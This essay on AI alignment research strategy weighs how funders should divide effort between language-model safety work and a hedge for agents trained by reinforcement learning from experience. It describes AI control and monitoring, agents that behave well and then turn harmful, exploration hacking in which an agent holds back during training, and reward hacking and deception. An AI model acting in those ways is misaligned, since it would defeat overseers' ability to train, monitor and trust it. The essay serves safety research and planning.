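On the mixed path, the value of research on monitoring would depend partly on what developers choose. Korbak lists four threats: reasoning that drifts away from readable English, training that directly rewards or punishes what the reasoning looks like, side effects of other training, and new designs that reason without words. More RL could plausibly bring on the first three. Developers can resist them by giving up some performance, as DeepSeek did when it kept R1's reasoning in one language. The Frontier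 Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from an industry body set up by leading AI companies, recommends that developers measure how readable the reasoning is and consider the result before releasing a model. It also warns that technical and commercial pressures could end the opportunity to monitor reasoning. If companies follow the advice, much of the research on monitoring would remain useful, though that could change if one company gained a big advantage from reasoning without words.

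Work on a model's character also depends on human writing. Post-training teams, and the smaller groups that specialise in character, try to strengthen good traits that a model picked up from that writing. Arb estimates that between one and ten people study how stories about AI in the training text affect models' behaviour. Arb's summary of the thinking behind post-training includes the assumption that models learn a roughly human set of concepts, which is reasonable for a system trained on most of the internet.

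The value of this work on the mixed path depends on whether character persists through years of RL, which nobody has tested at scale. An agent on the experience-first path would have no human character to strengthen. Some of the more basic post-training methods would still carry over, because a person can watch two recordings of an agent and pick the better one even if the agent doesn't speak.

### Control and theory

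AI control assumes that a system is misaligned and looks for ways to get useful work out of it while preventing sabotage. Between 5 and 50 people work on it. A protocol that limits what an agent can access, or has a trusted model check each action, doesn't depend much on how the agent learned. Control would still be weaker on the experience-first path, since the checker would see the agent's actions without any accompanying reasoning, and the actions might be hard to interpret.

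Theory carries over best, because theorists usually write about any agent that learns or chooses. The work on learned reward functions is a good example. Fluri and colleagues argue that a reward model can have a low error in training and still lead to a bad result. Suppose an agent can choose among 1,000 plans, and the reward model scores 999 of them perfectly. The last plan is harmful and truly worth −10, but the reward model gives it +10. The average error is only

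20 ÷ 1,000 = 0.02

But if no other plan scores more than 5, an agent that looks for the highest score will choose the harmful one. Its regret, the true value of the best plan minus that of the plan it chose, is 5 − (−10) = 15. More accurate training on ordinary plans wouldn't help, because the agent's search would still lead it to the exception. This applies equally to a chatbot with a reward model and to Silver and Sutton's fitness agent.

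But theory often produces little that engineers can use, whichever path AI development takes. Seven of Arb's theoretical agendas have between 13 and 63 people in total. Researchers pursue one of them, High-Actuation Spaces, partly because they expect later AI to run on hardware so different that today's interpretability tools would stop working.

A good deal of RL safety research may also carry over to language models. *AI Agent Safety is a Reinforcement Learning Problem*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, argues that many failures of today's AI agents are of a kind RL researchers have studied for decades, because these agents pursue long-term objectives through actions with delayed consequences. If that is right, a funder who paid for RL safety research as a hedge would lose less should the field never return to RL from experience.

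### The estimates side by side

The staff numbers in the table are Arb's for 2025. Each carry-over figure is a judgement, based on the arguments above, of how much of the work's value on the language-model path would carry over. These figures exclude the indirect help that trustworthy language models could give.

| Agenda | Rough size | Carry-over to the mixed path (judgement) | Carry-over to the experience-first path (judgement) |
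|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training on human examples and feedback | Over 500 people | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Interpretability | 384–934, with much double counting | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Behavioural evaluations | 34 papers on capabilities, 13 on autonomy | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Deliberately misaligned models | 10–50 on emergent misalignment, the closest agenda | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Honesty training and lie detection | 10–50 on lie detection | 0.7 | 0.1 |
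| Reading the chain of thought | 10–100 | 0.4 | Near 0 |
| Shaping character | No estimate | 0.5 | Near 0 |
| Control | 5–50 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Theory of agents and learning | 13–63 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| RL safety | 20–70 | Largely designed for it | Largely designed for it |
| Brain-like AGI safety | 1–5 | 0.4 | Designed for it |

The order of the rows within each column is more trustworthy than the numbers. Someone who thinks a pretrained character will survive any amount of RL would put 0.9 for character in the mixed column, and Byrnes would probably put a number close to zero.

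Most alignment researchers work on post-training or interpretability. Assuming 500 people in post-training and the middle of the range for interpretability, their average carry-over is about 0.7 to the mixed path and 0.3 to the experience-first path. The experience-first average depends heavily on interpretability. If interpretability tools kept only 0.1 of their value on agents trained without language, that average would fall from 0.31 to 0.14. Researchers could reduce this uncertainty with fairly little effort by trying their current language-model tools on the strongest available agents that learned without text.

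On these estimates, most current work would still be useful on the mixed path, and a funder who cares mainly about that path can identify the exceptions. Current work covers the experience-first path much less well. The gaps include the problem Byrnes considers central, which is how to make the resulting agent care about people at all.

### Work that few people are doing

#### Reward functions

Byrnes imagines future engineers who have nearly built a powerful RL agent but still have to write its reward function. By then, trial and error will no longer be safe, so he wants them to have a literature on what the reward should be. That literature is small because RL researchers have always been more interested in how to maximise a reward than in how to choose one. It includes rewards for curiosity, extra rewards for partial progress, and inverse RL, which infers a reward from what people do.

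A team of three could write down a dozen candidate reward functions, train small agents on each in a simulated world with other creatures, and publish how each one failed. Nobody appears to have published a budget for this, but at an assumed $200,000 per person for salary and overheads, the team would cost $600,000 a year, and small simulations would add little. By Byrnes's estimate of current funding, the team would be a large addition to the non-language part of the field.

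The mathematical side is also short of people. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* sets out a programme to give reward learning a firm theoretical basis. Its author says the work has proved very tractable and that few people do it. He has an interest in attracting colleagues, but Arb's counts also suggest that few people do this work.

#### Where human kindness comes from

One of the research programmes Byrnes rates most highly is to work out which innate rewards make people care about one another. He says neuroscientists have written thousands of papers on how the brain learns from reward, but almost none on what the brain rewards. One person could do some of the work through reading and theory alone, for the price of a salary. Mapping the hypothalamus circuits he thinks are responsible would need an academic laboratory, and he doesn't estimate the cost.

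Even if the plan succeeds, it might not be enough. Byrnes worries most that human social instincts may work well only in beings that think at human speed and live among others of roughly equal power. An AI wouldn't stay in that position for long. The work also depends on very few people and, as far as Arb's list shows, on one funder, the Astera Institute, which has supported Byrnes since August 2022.

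#### Systems that never stop learning

Outside its section on evaluations, Arb's review lists no agenda devoted to the safety of continual learners. The closest agenda, which has 1 to 10 people working on it, studies how to supervise AI systems as they improve other AI systems, and includes tracking how behaviour drifts. Herd has written separately about how lasting memory changes the alignment of language models.

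The basic difficulty is that an agent may keep a goal while its understanding of the goal changes. Suppose engineers teach it to value being helpful. Later it concludes that a devout believer's religion is false and has to decide whether talking him out of it would be helpful. Its training examples don't settle the question, because part of what people mean by "helpful" favors doing so and part favors leaving him alone. A frozen model will also meet such cases, but it can't learn from its answers. A continual learner might meet thousands of them, and each decision could shape how it understands the next.

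For the mixed path, a small team could train an open language model to be honest, then keep updating it on ordinary work for several months and run the same short set of honesty tests after each update. If honesty faded, the team could mix a few of the original honesty training examples into every update and measure how many were needed to stop the decline. Ten runs the size of Nvidia's ProRL run, which used about 16,000 GPU-hours, would cost about $320,000 at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, less than the team's salaries. A company that already updates its product from live use could do the same thing with better data.

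For the experience-first path, the team would need agents that learn continually from the beginning, like the one that cut down its own forest. These agents take little compute to train, but they are simple, so the results would be better evidence of which safeguards fail than of which would hold in a stronger system.

#### Deception without words

Two open questions in UK AISI's programme would suit a team that wanted to study non-language agents directly. One is whether researchers can build an agent that behaves well until it has taken a certain number of steps, or collected a certain amount of reward, and then becomes harmful. They could then compare how well different detection methods find it before the switch. This agent would be a non-language counterpart to the deliberately misaligned language models, and a grid world would be enough for a first attempt.

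The other is exploration hacking, in which an agent avoids trying its best options during training so that training can't change its behaviour. The programme suggests a test for agents that compete in pairs. Researchers freeze one player and keep training its opponent. If the frozen player's reward hardly falls, the player probably wasn't holding anything back. If the reward falls a lot, the player had weaknesses that more honest exploration might have removed, but it may just have been a poor player. Telling these explanations apart would be a worthwhile project that doesn't need a language model.

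Funding may not be the main constraint on this work. Byrnes says the field is small but not saturated, and that people with good ideas for it have a decent chance of finding funding. He also says funders have a decent chance of finding such people, which is harder to believe for an agenda with one to five researchers.

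## How to divide effort under uncertainty

Whether a few dozen people are enough to prepare for a return to RL depends on how likely the strongest systems are to learn mainly from experience, how much of the work on language models would also apply to those systems, and how soon extra researchers stop adding much. A simple formula can combine these three judgements. Nobody knows the right numbers to put into it, so its main use is to show which disagreements would change a funder's decision.

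### A formula for the best split

The formula is only an illustration. It imagines that the whole field divides its effort between language models and a hedge against one other path, and it uses three quantities:

- p is the probability that the hedged path occurs.
- x is the share of effort that goes to the hedge.
- t is the carry-over fraction of language-model work to the hedged path.

If the hedged path occurs, the useful effort is x + t(1 − x), which is the hedge plus whatever survives of the language-model work. If the language-model path occurs, the useful effort is 1 − x, assuming for now that the hedge is worthless there. Suppose also that every doubling of useful effort does the same amount of good, so that benefits grow with the logarithm of effort. The expected benefit is then

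p · ln(x + t(1 − x)) + (1 − p) · ln(1 − x)

Moving a little effort into the hedge raises the first term and lowers the second. The best split is the point where the gain equals the loss:

p(1 − t) / (x + t(1 − x)) = (1 − p) / (1 − x)

Solving this for x gives

x = (p − t) / (1 − t)

or zero if t is at least as large as p.

At the best split, the effort that is useful on the hedged path equals a fraction p of the total. Work on language models supplies part of that, and the hedge makes up the rest. For example, if p is 0.3 and t is 0.2, the hedge should get 12.5% of the effort. The other 87.5% goes to language models, and a fifth of it carries over, which adds 17.5% for a total of 30%. If t were 0.3, language-model work would cover the whole 30%, and the hedge would get no effort.

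| Probability of the hedged path | No carry-over | Carry-over 0.1 | Carry-over 0.2 | Carry-over 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 20% | 11% | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 30% | 22% | 12.5% | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 44% | 37.5% | 29% |

Current work seems to carry over to the mixed path at about 0.7, so under this formula a funder would fund a separate hedge for that path only if she thought it more than 70% likely. She would do better to choose language-model projects that will remain useful with more RL. For the experience-first path, the estimate was about 0.3, or 0.14 if interpretability tools transfer badly. If that path has a 30% probability, the formula gives no hedge at 0.3 and a 19% hedge at 0.14.

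#### Why an average carry-over can mislead

The formula's assumption that all alignment work is interchangeable is hard to believe, because it implies that enough interpretability research could make up for having no idea what reward to give an agent.

Suppose safety on the experience-first path depends equally on catching an agent that sabotages its overseers and on giving the agent a reason to care about people. Language-model work carries over at 0.6 to the first problem and not at all to the second, so the average is 0.3. At a probability of 30%, the formula therefore gives a hedge of zero. But if each problem has its own diminishing returns, the best plan is to spend 15% of all effort on the second problem, because language-model work doesn't help with it.

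Someone who thinks Byrnes has identified a separate problem should hedge even if most current research transfers fairly well, while someone who thinks good monitoring could make up for an uncaring agent can use the average. This disagreement matters more than most disputes about the exact value of t.

### What would justify a larger hedge

A funder might care more about the hedged path than its probability suggests, because she expects its alignment problem to be worse. If she gives it twice the weight, the probability in the formula becomes

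(2 × 0.3) / (2 × 0.3 + 0.7) ≈ 0.46

and with a carry-over of 0.2 the best share rises from 12.5% to about 33%.

The weighting also makes the decision matter more. Without it, going from no hedge to the best hedge does as much good as expanding the whole field by about 3%, so a funder who got the share wrong would lose little. With it, the same change does as much good as expanding the field by about 19%.

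Neglect is a less straightforward reason for extra weight. The logarithm already gives more weight to areas where few alignment researchers work, so adding weight for their absence would count it twice. But it doesn't account for work done by anyone else. Companies that sell language models have commercial reasons to fix a coding assistant that cheats, with or without philanthropic money. Few companies have a product that depends on giving a simulated creature the right social instincts, so a funder can fairly give that work some extra weight.

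The hedge may also be useful if language models stay at the centre. Let s be the fraction of its value that it keeps there. The best share becomes

x = p / (1 − s) − (1 − p) · t / (1 − t)

With p at 0.3 and t at 0.2, an s of 0.3 doubles the share from 12.5% to 25%, and an s of 0.5 raises it to 42.5%. Work on learned reward functions probably has an s at the higher end, since companies also train language models with them. Work on the hypothalamus has an s near zero. A funder who doubts the experience-first forecast can still find hedges she wouldn't regret, mostly in the theory of reward and in RL safety.

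### How quickly extra research stops helping

The logarithm comes from a common rule of thumb about research. Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, calls it the law of logarithmic returns and offers it as a first approximation, like Moore's law. He draws partly on the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who found that scientific fields produced first-rate discoveries at a steady rate while their resources grew exponentially. New drug approvals in the United States show the same pattern, although other causes may contribute.

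A second post by Cotton-Barratt explains why this might happen. A field might have 30 equally valuable problems, of which ten take about one person-year each, ten take 10 and ten take 100. If researchers start with the easiest, the first ten solutions take 10 person-years, the next ten take 100 and the last ten take 1,000, so each tenfold increase in effort adds roughly the same benefit. This remains a reasonable approximation even if researchers can't tell which problems are easy and work on all of them at once. In one of his simulations, the logarithmic rule implied that extra effort would be a fifth as valuable after 1,000 units of work as after 200, and the true figure was about a quarter.

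The argument holds only if the difficulties are spread over several orders of magnitude and are unrelated to the benefits, and if no single discovery is worth far more than the rest. The last condition may well be false for alignment. If most of the value comes from finding one reward function that makes an agent care about people, there will seem to be no progress for years and then a great deal at once. For such cases, Cotton-Barratt recommends treating the field as one problem of unknown difficulty. Expected returns are still roughly logarithmic, because if the problem is equally likely to take 10, 100 or 1,000 person-years, each tenfold increase in effort adds the same chance of solving it.

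He also warns that the rule breaks down at the start of a field, where returns may be higher, and that is where most hedge research is. He cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who counted first-rate contributors and found logarithmic returns in mature fields but square-root returns in young ones. Under a square-root rule, a field that quadruples in size produces twice as much, so a small hedge field could grow for longer before the next researcher added much less than the last. (It is unclear whether counting good contributors is a fair measure of progress.)

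Other estimates also have returns diminishing more slowly than a logarithm would imply. In *Worldview Diversification*, written when he ran the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, Karnofsky (2016) guessed that once funding for a cause like AI risk had reached tens of millions of dollars a year, giving ten times as much would accomplish about twice as much. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* reports that the same foundation treats returns to grants as logarithmic by default, but has used a gentler curve for GiveWell, which recommends global health charities. On that curve, marginal value is inversely proportional to the 0.375th power of spending, so ten times the money does about 4.2 times the good.

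This table applies each rule to both fields, with a 30% probability of the hedged path.

| Result of ten times the effort | Best hedge, no carry-over | Best hedge, carry-over 0.2 | Carry-over 0.2, hedged path given double weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed gain (logarithmic) | 30% | 12.5% | 33% |
| 2 times the good (Karnofsky's guess) | 23% | 2% | 28% |
| 3.2 times (square root) | 16% | 0 | 21% |
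| 4.2 times (the GiveWell curve) | 9% | 0 | 14% |

Logarithmic returns favour hedging more than any of the alternatives. If returns diminish slowly, a funder loses little by putting everything into the likelier path, because the thousandth researcher on language models is still quite productive. The case for a 12.5% hedge therefore depends heavily on the assumption of logarithmic returns, while the case for a 33% hedge depends on it much less.

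The logarithm also treats a problem that nobody works on as infinitely bad, which exaggerates the value of the first few people. This affects the example with two separate problems, where the logarithm gave a 15% hedge. Replacing it with Karnofsky's guess lowers the best share to about 8%, so some work on a problem that language-model research doesn't touch is still justified under milder assumptions.

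### What the economics of parallel research adds

In the 1950s, economists at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force, studied the related question of when to develop several designs at once. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, found that doing so makes most sense when the Air Force wants a large technical advance, can't tell which design is best and can build prototypes cheaply compared with the finished system.

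His later paper, from 1961, has a worked example that Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, goes through. A prototype fighter costs $10 million and takes 20 months. With a probability of 0.4 it proves to be a good design, which takes another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise it takes another $100 million and 50 months. A single prototype leads to an average total of

10 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100 = $90 million

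and 58 months. If the Air Force builds two prototypes at once, the chance that both are poor falls to 0.36. The average cost is then $88 million and the average time 50.8 months, so the apparently wasteful plan is both cheaper and faster. Three prototypes cost slightly more but save more time, and they are the best choice if each month of delay costs $1 million.

Scherer objects that Nelson never considered building prototypes one after another. If the Air Force tests up to three prototypes in turn, moving to the next only if the last was poor, the average cost falls to $80.4 million but the wait rises to 65.7 months. Parallel work therefore mainly saves time, and is worth the extra cost if time is short or the prize is large.

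The example fits only part of the alignment problem. The Air Force could choose which fighter to finish, but alignment funders can't choose how AI companies will train their systems. The fighters were also substitutes for each other, whereas a good method for aligning chatbots can't make up for the lack of one for RL agents. Nelson's reasoning applies better within the work that prepares for a return to RL, where any one successful approach to the reward function might be enough. There it favours backing several cheap approaches over one large programme.

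Experts' rankings of those approaches may also be unreliable. In 1942 the US government backed five ways of producing material for an atomic bomb, each expected to cost about $100 million, and it took four into production. Scherer notes that the ranking of their apparent prospects changed several times between 1940 and 1943.

When each approach is unlikely to work, many may be needed. In one of Scherer's examples, every project has a 5% chance of success, and it takes 60 of them to reach a 95% chance that at least one works. Ten projects would give a 40% chance. At those odds, a few dozen people working as a hedge are unlikely to solve a hard problem outright, but they can learn which ideas fail and train people who could expand the work later.

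RAND's *Exploring Parallel Development in the Context of Agile Acquisition* cautions, based on later military projects, that parallel development isn't always appropriate and that planners who use it have to judge the technical risks accurately. That is difficult in alignment research, where experts disagree about what the main risk is.

#### Teams don't come in fractions

The formula can allot a tenth of a researcher, but in practice research needs a team. Scherer found that when trial results are very unequal, the best number of trials falls as each one becomes more expensive. It therefore makes sense to fund fewer separate attempts at a hedge that requires a neuroscience laboratory than at one that requires a laptop.

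Karnofsky gives a rough idea of the fewest staff a funder can usefully assign to a cause. He saw a huge benefit in having one person work on it full time, with one to three colleagues who knew enough to give informed feedback, and rapidly diminishing returns after that. A research team presumably needs at least as many people who can check each other's work.

In a field of 600 people, a 12.5% share is 75 people, enough for a dozen or more teams, but in a laboratory with eight researchers it is one person with nobody to discuss the work with. Such a laboratory should usually do one thing well and leave diversifying to funders who can see the whole field.

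### What probability to use

No one has published an estimate of the probability that the strongest systems will learn mainly from experience. The most frequently cited figure comes from a survey for a 2025 panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67% were academics and 19% worked for companies.

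The formula needs a probability, but 0.76 is the share of people who hold an opinion, so using it would be a mistake. If the 76% gave current approaches a 20% chance on average and everyone else gave them 70%, the group's average would be 32%. The remaining 68% would cover every alternative, including learning from experience, systems with built-in logic, and inventions nobody has thought of.

"Current approaches" is also a poor match for the language-model path. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* treats the two as the same, but current approaches already included RL when people answered. Respondents might have disagreed about whether a language model that gained most of its ability from RL and continual learning counted as a current approach. The panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, so the answers also predate most of the recent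 growth in RL and all of this year's progress.

Respondents could also choose which topics to answer questions about. AAAI (2025) says that 31% of them answered the questions on embodied AI, and warns that this group was self-selected. Those who answered the AGI questions may not have been typical either.

Other published numbers answer other questions:

- Sutton said in a 2024 interview that there was a 25% chance of understanding intelligence by 2030. Understanding it isn't the same as building it, and he has a stake in the answer.
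- *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a 25% chance of an advance as important as language models within three years, and of one as important as deep learning within five.
- Herd's range of 50% to 90% for language models with added faculties leaves 10% to 50% for everything else.

The estimates in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* come from Lindy's law, which says that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. In the law's usual form, the probability that something that has lasted T years will last at least s more is T / (T + s). It therefore has a 25% chance of ending within a third of its current age, or a little over five years for a 16-year-old approach. The method uses no information about AI except dates, so it can suggest that a new paradigm may come soon, but not that it will be RL from experience or do without pretraining.

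One of Byrnes's readers, an AI safety researcher, gave the estimate closest to the question. He thought that if AGI arrives before 2035, there is about a 65% chance that it will basically have come from scaling language models, including those trained with a lot of RL. He gave only about a 30% chance that superintelligence will come from scaling language models, and he was even less confident in that estimate. So the right p depends on which system a funder is worried about. Someone who thinks the first AGI will be the dangerous one should use a lower p than someone who worries about what AGI builds next.

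Byrnes generally avoids arguing in public about the odds of a brain-like system because he worries that the reasons could help someone build one. Some of the best arguments for a high p may therefore be missing from the public debate, and outsiders can't evaluate them.

Suppose experience-first systems account for half of the 10% to 50% left over from Herd's estimate, so that p is 5% to 25%. With an average carry-over of 0.3, the formula gives a hedge of zero unless the funder gives the path extra weight. She would need to weight it by more than 1.3 if p is 25%, and by more than eight if p is 5%. If language-model work doesn't touch half of the problem, the logarithmic version gives a hedge of 2.5% to 12.5% without any extra weight. That is close to the range of estimates for what the field does now, so the case for a large expansion depends on the path being unusually dangerous or more likely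 than assumed here.

### Where the next grant should go

The formula gives the best split for the whole field's spending, but a single funder controls only a small part of the total. She should spend all of her money on whichever side gets less than its share under the formula.

Suppose the target is for 12.5% of the field to work on the hedge, and 21 of its 600 people, or 3.5%, do so now. An extra researcher would then do about a third more good on the hedge than on language models. A funder with $2 million a year could support ten people at an assumed $200,000 each. Putting all ten on the hedge would raise its share to 5.1%, while applying the 12.5% target to her own grants, and so funding one or two, would raise it to only about 3.6%. Reaching the target would take around 62 more hedge researchers, at a cost of $12 million a year, so she can spend her whole budget on the hedge without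 overshooting.

If 75 of the 600 already work on the hedge, the field is at the target and she has no reason to favour either side. Both counts are within the published estimates. A better census of who works on what would therefore help her more than a more precise value of p, and would probably be easier to get.

Other funders complicate this. If ten of them notice the same gap and each tries to fill it alone, the hedge field could get ten times the money it needs one year and lose it the next. A large funder might also withdraw when smaller ones arrive, which would leave the total unchanged. Funders can avoid most of these problems by telling each other what they plan to pay for.

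The advice to give everything to one side also depends on that side having good projects to fund. When a funder can't find a strong hedge project, such as one on reward functions, a strong project on language models is usually the better grant, even if the hedge topic is neglected.

### What researchers and funders favour

Most of the field has in effect chosen to concentrate on language models. Byrnes estimates in *Foom & Doom 1* that probably more than 95% of people in AI alignment, safety and governance see language models as on a smooth path to superintelligence. He adds that many of them will agree, if asked, that AI methods might change a lot before then, but answer every other question as if the methods wouldn't change.

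A field can neglect a plausible path even when every researcher in it is reasonable. If 100 researchers all think the language-model path is 70% likely, and each works on the path she thinks is most likely, all 100 will work on language models. Nobody will prepare for the 30% chance that AI takes another path, even though none of them has misjudged the probability.

A better argument for concentrating on language models is that if they could do the alignment research for whatever comes next, work on them would carry over almost completely and no hedge would be necessary. But people would still have to check that research. One participant in a discussion of the MATS programme, which pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, concluded that the field should train more people to find flaws in research and fewer to produce it. On that view, a small group of people who understand RL agents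 would be valuable even if AI systems wrote all the papers.

Byrnes wants a dedicated minority to work on brain-like AGI now, though he doesn't appear to have published a target for its size. MATS has taken a similar approach across a wider range of ideas. In 2023 its staff said the programme supported a diverse set of research agendas that might prove useful in different possible futures, from testing models for dangerous abilities to theory meant to apply to any architecture. One of its leaders said that research like Byrnes's made up a minority of his own portfolio because he worried about relying too much on AI turning out to be like people.

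The same participant argued that, with limited people and perhaps little time, the field should develop only five to seven conceptual approaches to alignment, or even fewer, and put most of its effort into those it already had. Nelson's example gives this some support, since the third prototype was worth building and the fourth wasn't. But it also shows that the right number of approaches depends on the resources each one needs, and one researcher working with a grid world needs very few.

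Other researchers prefer work that would be useful on any path. Byrnes's reader with the 65% estimate says that most of his research makes no strong assumption about how AI will work, except that people can train it. By the formula, with the hedge at 3.5% of effort, p at 0.3 and t at 0.2, a general project is better than a dedicated hedge if it keeps at least 65% of a specialist's value on both paths. Once the hedge reaches its target of 12.5%, 56% is enough. Some work on control and on the theory of reward may meet that standard. The risk is that researchers will call a project general when they have tried it only on language models.

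#### Spreading money across worldviews

Karnofsky's essay makes the broadest case for diversifying. He defines a worldview as a set of debatable beliefs that favour one kind of giving, and argues that a large funder should put substantial money behind each worldview it finds highly plausible. His example has ten worldviews, one of which looks five times as good as the others. A basic budget achieves five units of good in that one and one unit in each of the other nine, so spreading ten such budgets evenly yields 5 + 9 = 14 units. Putting all ten into the best worldview yields ten units, because ten times the money does only twice the good.

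The comparison works only if the options are roughly similar in value. If one were 1,000 times as good as the rest, it should get all the money despite diminishing returns. Karnofsky also limits his advice to large funders that could transform several causes, and says it makes no sense for someone who gives $100,000 a year. This fits the reasoning about marginal grants, since a small donor can rely on the rest of the field to diversify.

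Only some of his reasons apply to the paths. He was thinking partly about moral disagreements, such as how much chickens matter, where there may be no common scale for comparing results. He therefore argues that people with different values would agree in advance to share resources. The dispute about how AI will learn doesn't need such a bargain, because it is mostly about facts and everyone in it wants to avoid the same catastrophe. His point about capacity applies more directly. A funder who already has staff and grantees in an area can expand quickly if her best guess changes, which is relevant to deciding when to spend.

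### Who should switch

The formula treats researchers as interchangeable, but they aren't. Someone who has spent five years learning to interpret language models might be very slow at neuroscience. With the hedge at 3.5%, p at 0.3 and t at 0.2, she should move to the hedge only if she would be at least 75% as productive there as in her present work. If the hedged path deserves double weight, that threshold falls to a little under 50%.

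Most established researchers on language models would probably fail the first test, and some would pass the second. People who haven't specialised yet would give up much less by working on the hedge. RL researchers at universities and neuroscientists who study motivation are also good candidates, and many of the RL researchers would be more productive on the hedge than on language models. A funder can therefore expand the hedge mainly by recruiting from these groups, without taking anyone away from work on the systems that companies already sell.

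Enthusiasm also matters. A researcher who thinks the experience-first path is unrealistic is unlikely to do good work on it, regardless of what the formula implies about the field's needs. Since researchers' beliefs differ, funders can get some diversification by supporting capable people with minority views.

### When alignment research speeds up the danger

Research meant to make a technology safer can also help people build it. *What just happened?*, an essay by someone who joined OpenAI in 2021, argues that alignment researchers did a great deal to advance AI over the past decade. One of its main examples is RLHF, which was developed by people motivated by safety and made language models much more useful. Another is WebGPT, a system that could browse the internet. Some researchers worked on it because they believed a model that could look things up would be more honest. It became the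 direct predecessor of ChatGPT, which brought many billions of dollars into the field.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, disputes how much it mattered. He thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations. In reply, the essay cites OpenAI's InstructGPT, where people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-weight model trained with RLHF to those of an ordinary model more than 100 times larger. That is good evidence that RLHF made models more useful, but it doesn't show how long other companies would have taken to do the same. The essay's author isn't confident that speeding up AI was bad overall, and is more concerned that researchers accepted convenient arguments for doing it.

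The same could happen with the hedge. To study how an RL agent's goals change as it learns, researchers may want an agent that learns better than any that exist. A small example shows how this could cancel the benefit. Suppose the experience-first path has a 10% chance of occurring and would end in catastrophe half the time, while other futures would do so a tenth of the time. The overall risk is

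0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 14%

A hedge that cuts the 50% to 45% lowers the total to 13.5%. If the same research also raises the chance of the path from 10% to 11.4%, the total returns to 14%. Small effects on which path occurs can therefore matter as much as real progress on safety. Research that only made the path occur a few years sooner would also do harm, by leaving less time to prepare.

Hedge projects differ in how much they would help people build stronger agents. A catalogue of reward functions that made simple agents behave badly would help very little. Work on keeping a continual learner honest is riskier, because a method that stops an agent from forgetting its honesty training might also stop it from forgetting other things, and forgetting is one of the main technical obstacles that Sutton and Javed want to remove. Working out the brain's learning algorithm would be riskier still.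 Byrnes plans instead to study what the brain rewards, which should help less with building a brain-like learner.

Research on language models has side effects too, as RLHF shows, so side effects alone aren't a reason to avoid studying reinforcement learning from experience as a hedge. But one more useful idea makes little difference to companies that already spend hundreds of billions of dollars, and it might make a large difference to a method that only a few small teams are pursuing. The contrast is weaker now that Ineffable Intelligence has $1.1 billion, since a well-funded company may soon find the same ideas without help.

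*What just happened?* warns about that last argument. Researchers at several companies told themselves that somebody else would do the work anyway, when often that was another group of safety researchers with the same excuse. The essay gives the same warning about the claim that faster progress now prevents a more sudden jump later, since people used it to defend speeding up almost every ingredient of AI. A funder shouldn't leave the judgement to the researchers who want the grant. She could ask someone with no stake in the project how much it would help a company like Ineffable, and agree with the team, before the work starts, on what to keep private.

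## Whether to pay for the hedge now or wait

A funder who has decided how much to spend on the hedge could spend it now, or save it until she knows more about how the strongest systems will learn. Waiting does little harm if a new paradigm (a fundamentally different way of building AI) is decades away and there is plenty of warning before it arrives. If it arrives suddenly, she may not have time to use the money she saved.

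### The case for waiting

Toby Ord set out the general reasoning in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). He says that the further off a threat is, the less people know about its form and about what would help. Someone who spends ten years on one approach to AI safety may learn that it was the wrong one, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done early has less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

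This applies fairly strongly to the experience-first path. Nobody has built a powerful agent of that kind, so researchers have to work with grid worlds and guess which features will matter. In a few years they might have real systems to study.

It is very unclear how long she would have to wait. In *Foom & Doom 1*, in mid-2025, Byrnes guessed that the next paradigm would take 5 to 25 years, or between 2030 and 2050. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that AGI could need a new paradigm without being far away, because new paradigms vary greatly in size. Neural networks date from the 1950s, modern deep learning from about 2010, the transformer design behind today's language models from 2017, RLHF chatbots from 2022 and reasoning models from 2024. Moving to the mixed path looks like one of the smaller, more frequent changes. The experience-first path would discard pretraining but keep deep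 learning, so it is probably a medium-sized change.

Ord was also writing when surveyed experts gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040 or 2050, then 25 to 35 years away. At the early end of Byrnes's range, about four years remain. Nearsightedness is a much weaker reason to delay when planning four years ahead than when planning 30 years ahead.

### What automated researchers have achieved

A newer reason to wait is that language models may soon do alignment research cheaply. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak in language models with little human help. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes agents that looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Anthropic says the agents outperformed human researchers.

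A broader test came in August, in Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten failures of language models, including deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks, power seeking and reward hacking. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a shared survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training a small open model on a single chip, and posted the result for the others to build on.

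The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

If a model answered honestly 40% of the time and training raised this to 91%, the method would have closed 85% of the gap to 100% (0.51/0.60). The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of three to five such figures, which is zero if any one test shows no improvement. An automatic check rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

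The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. The methods also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 researchers who had published on these failures supplied 30 ideas for seven of the ten, with up to eight hours to develop each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the human researchers.

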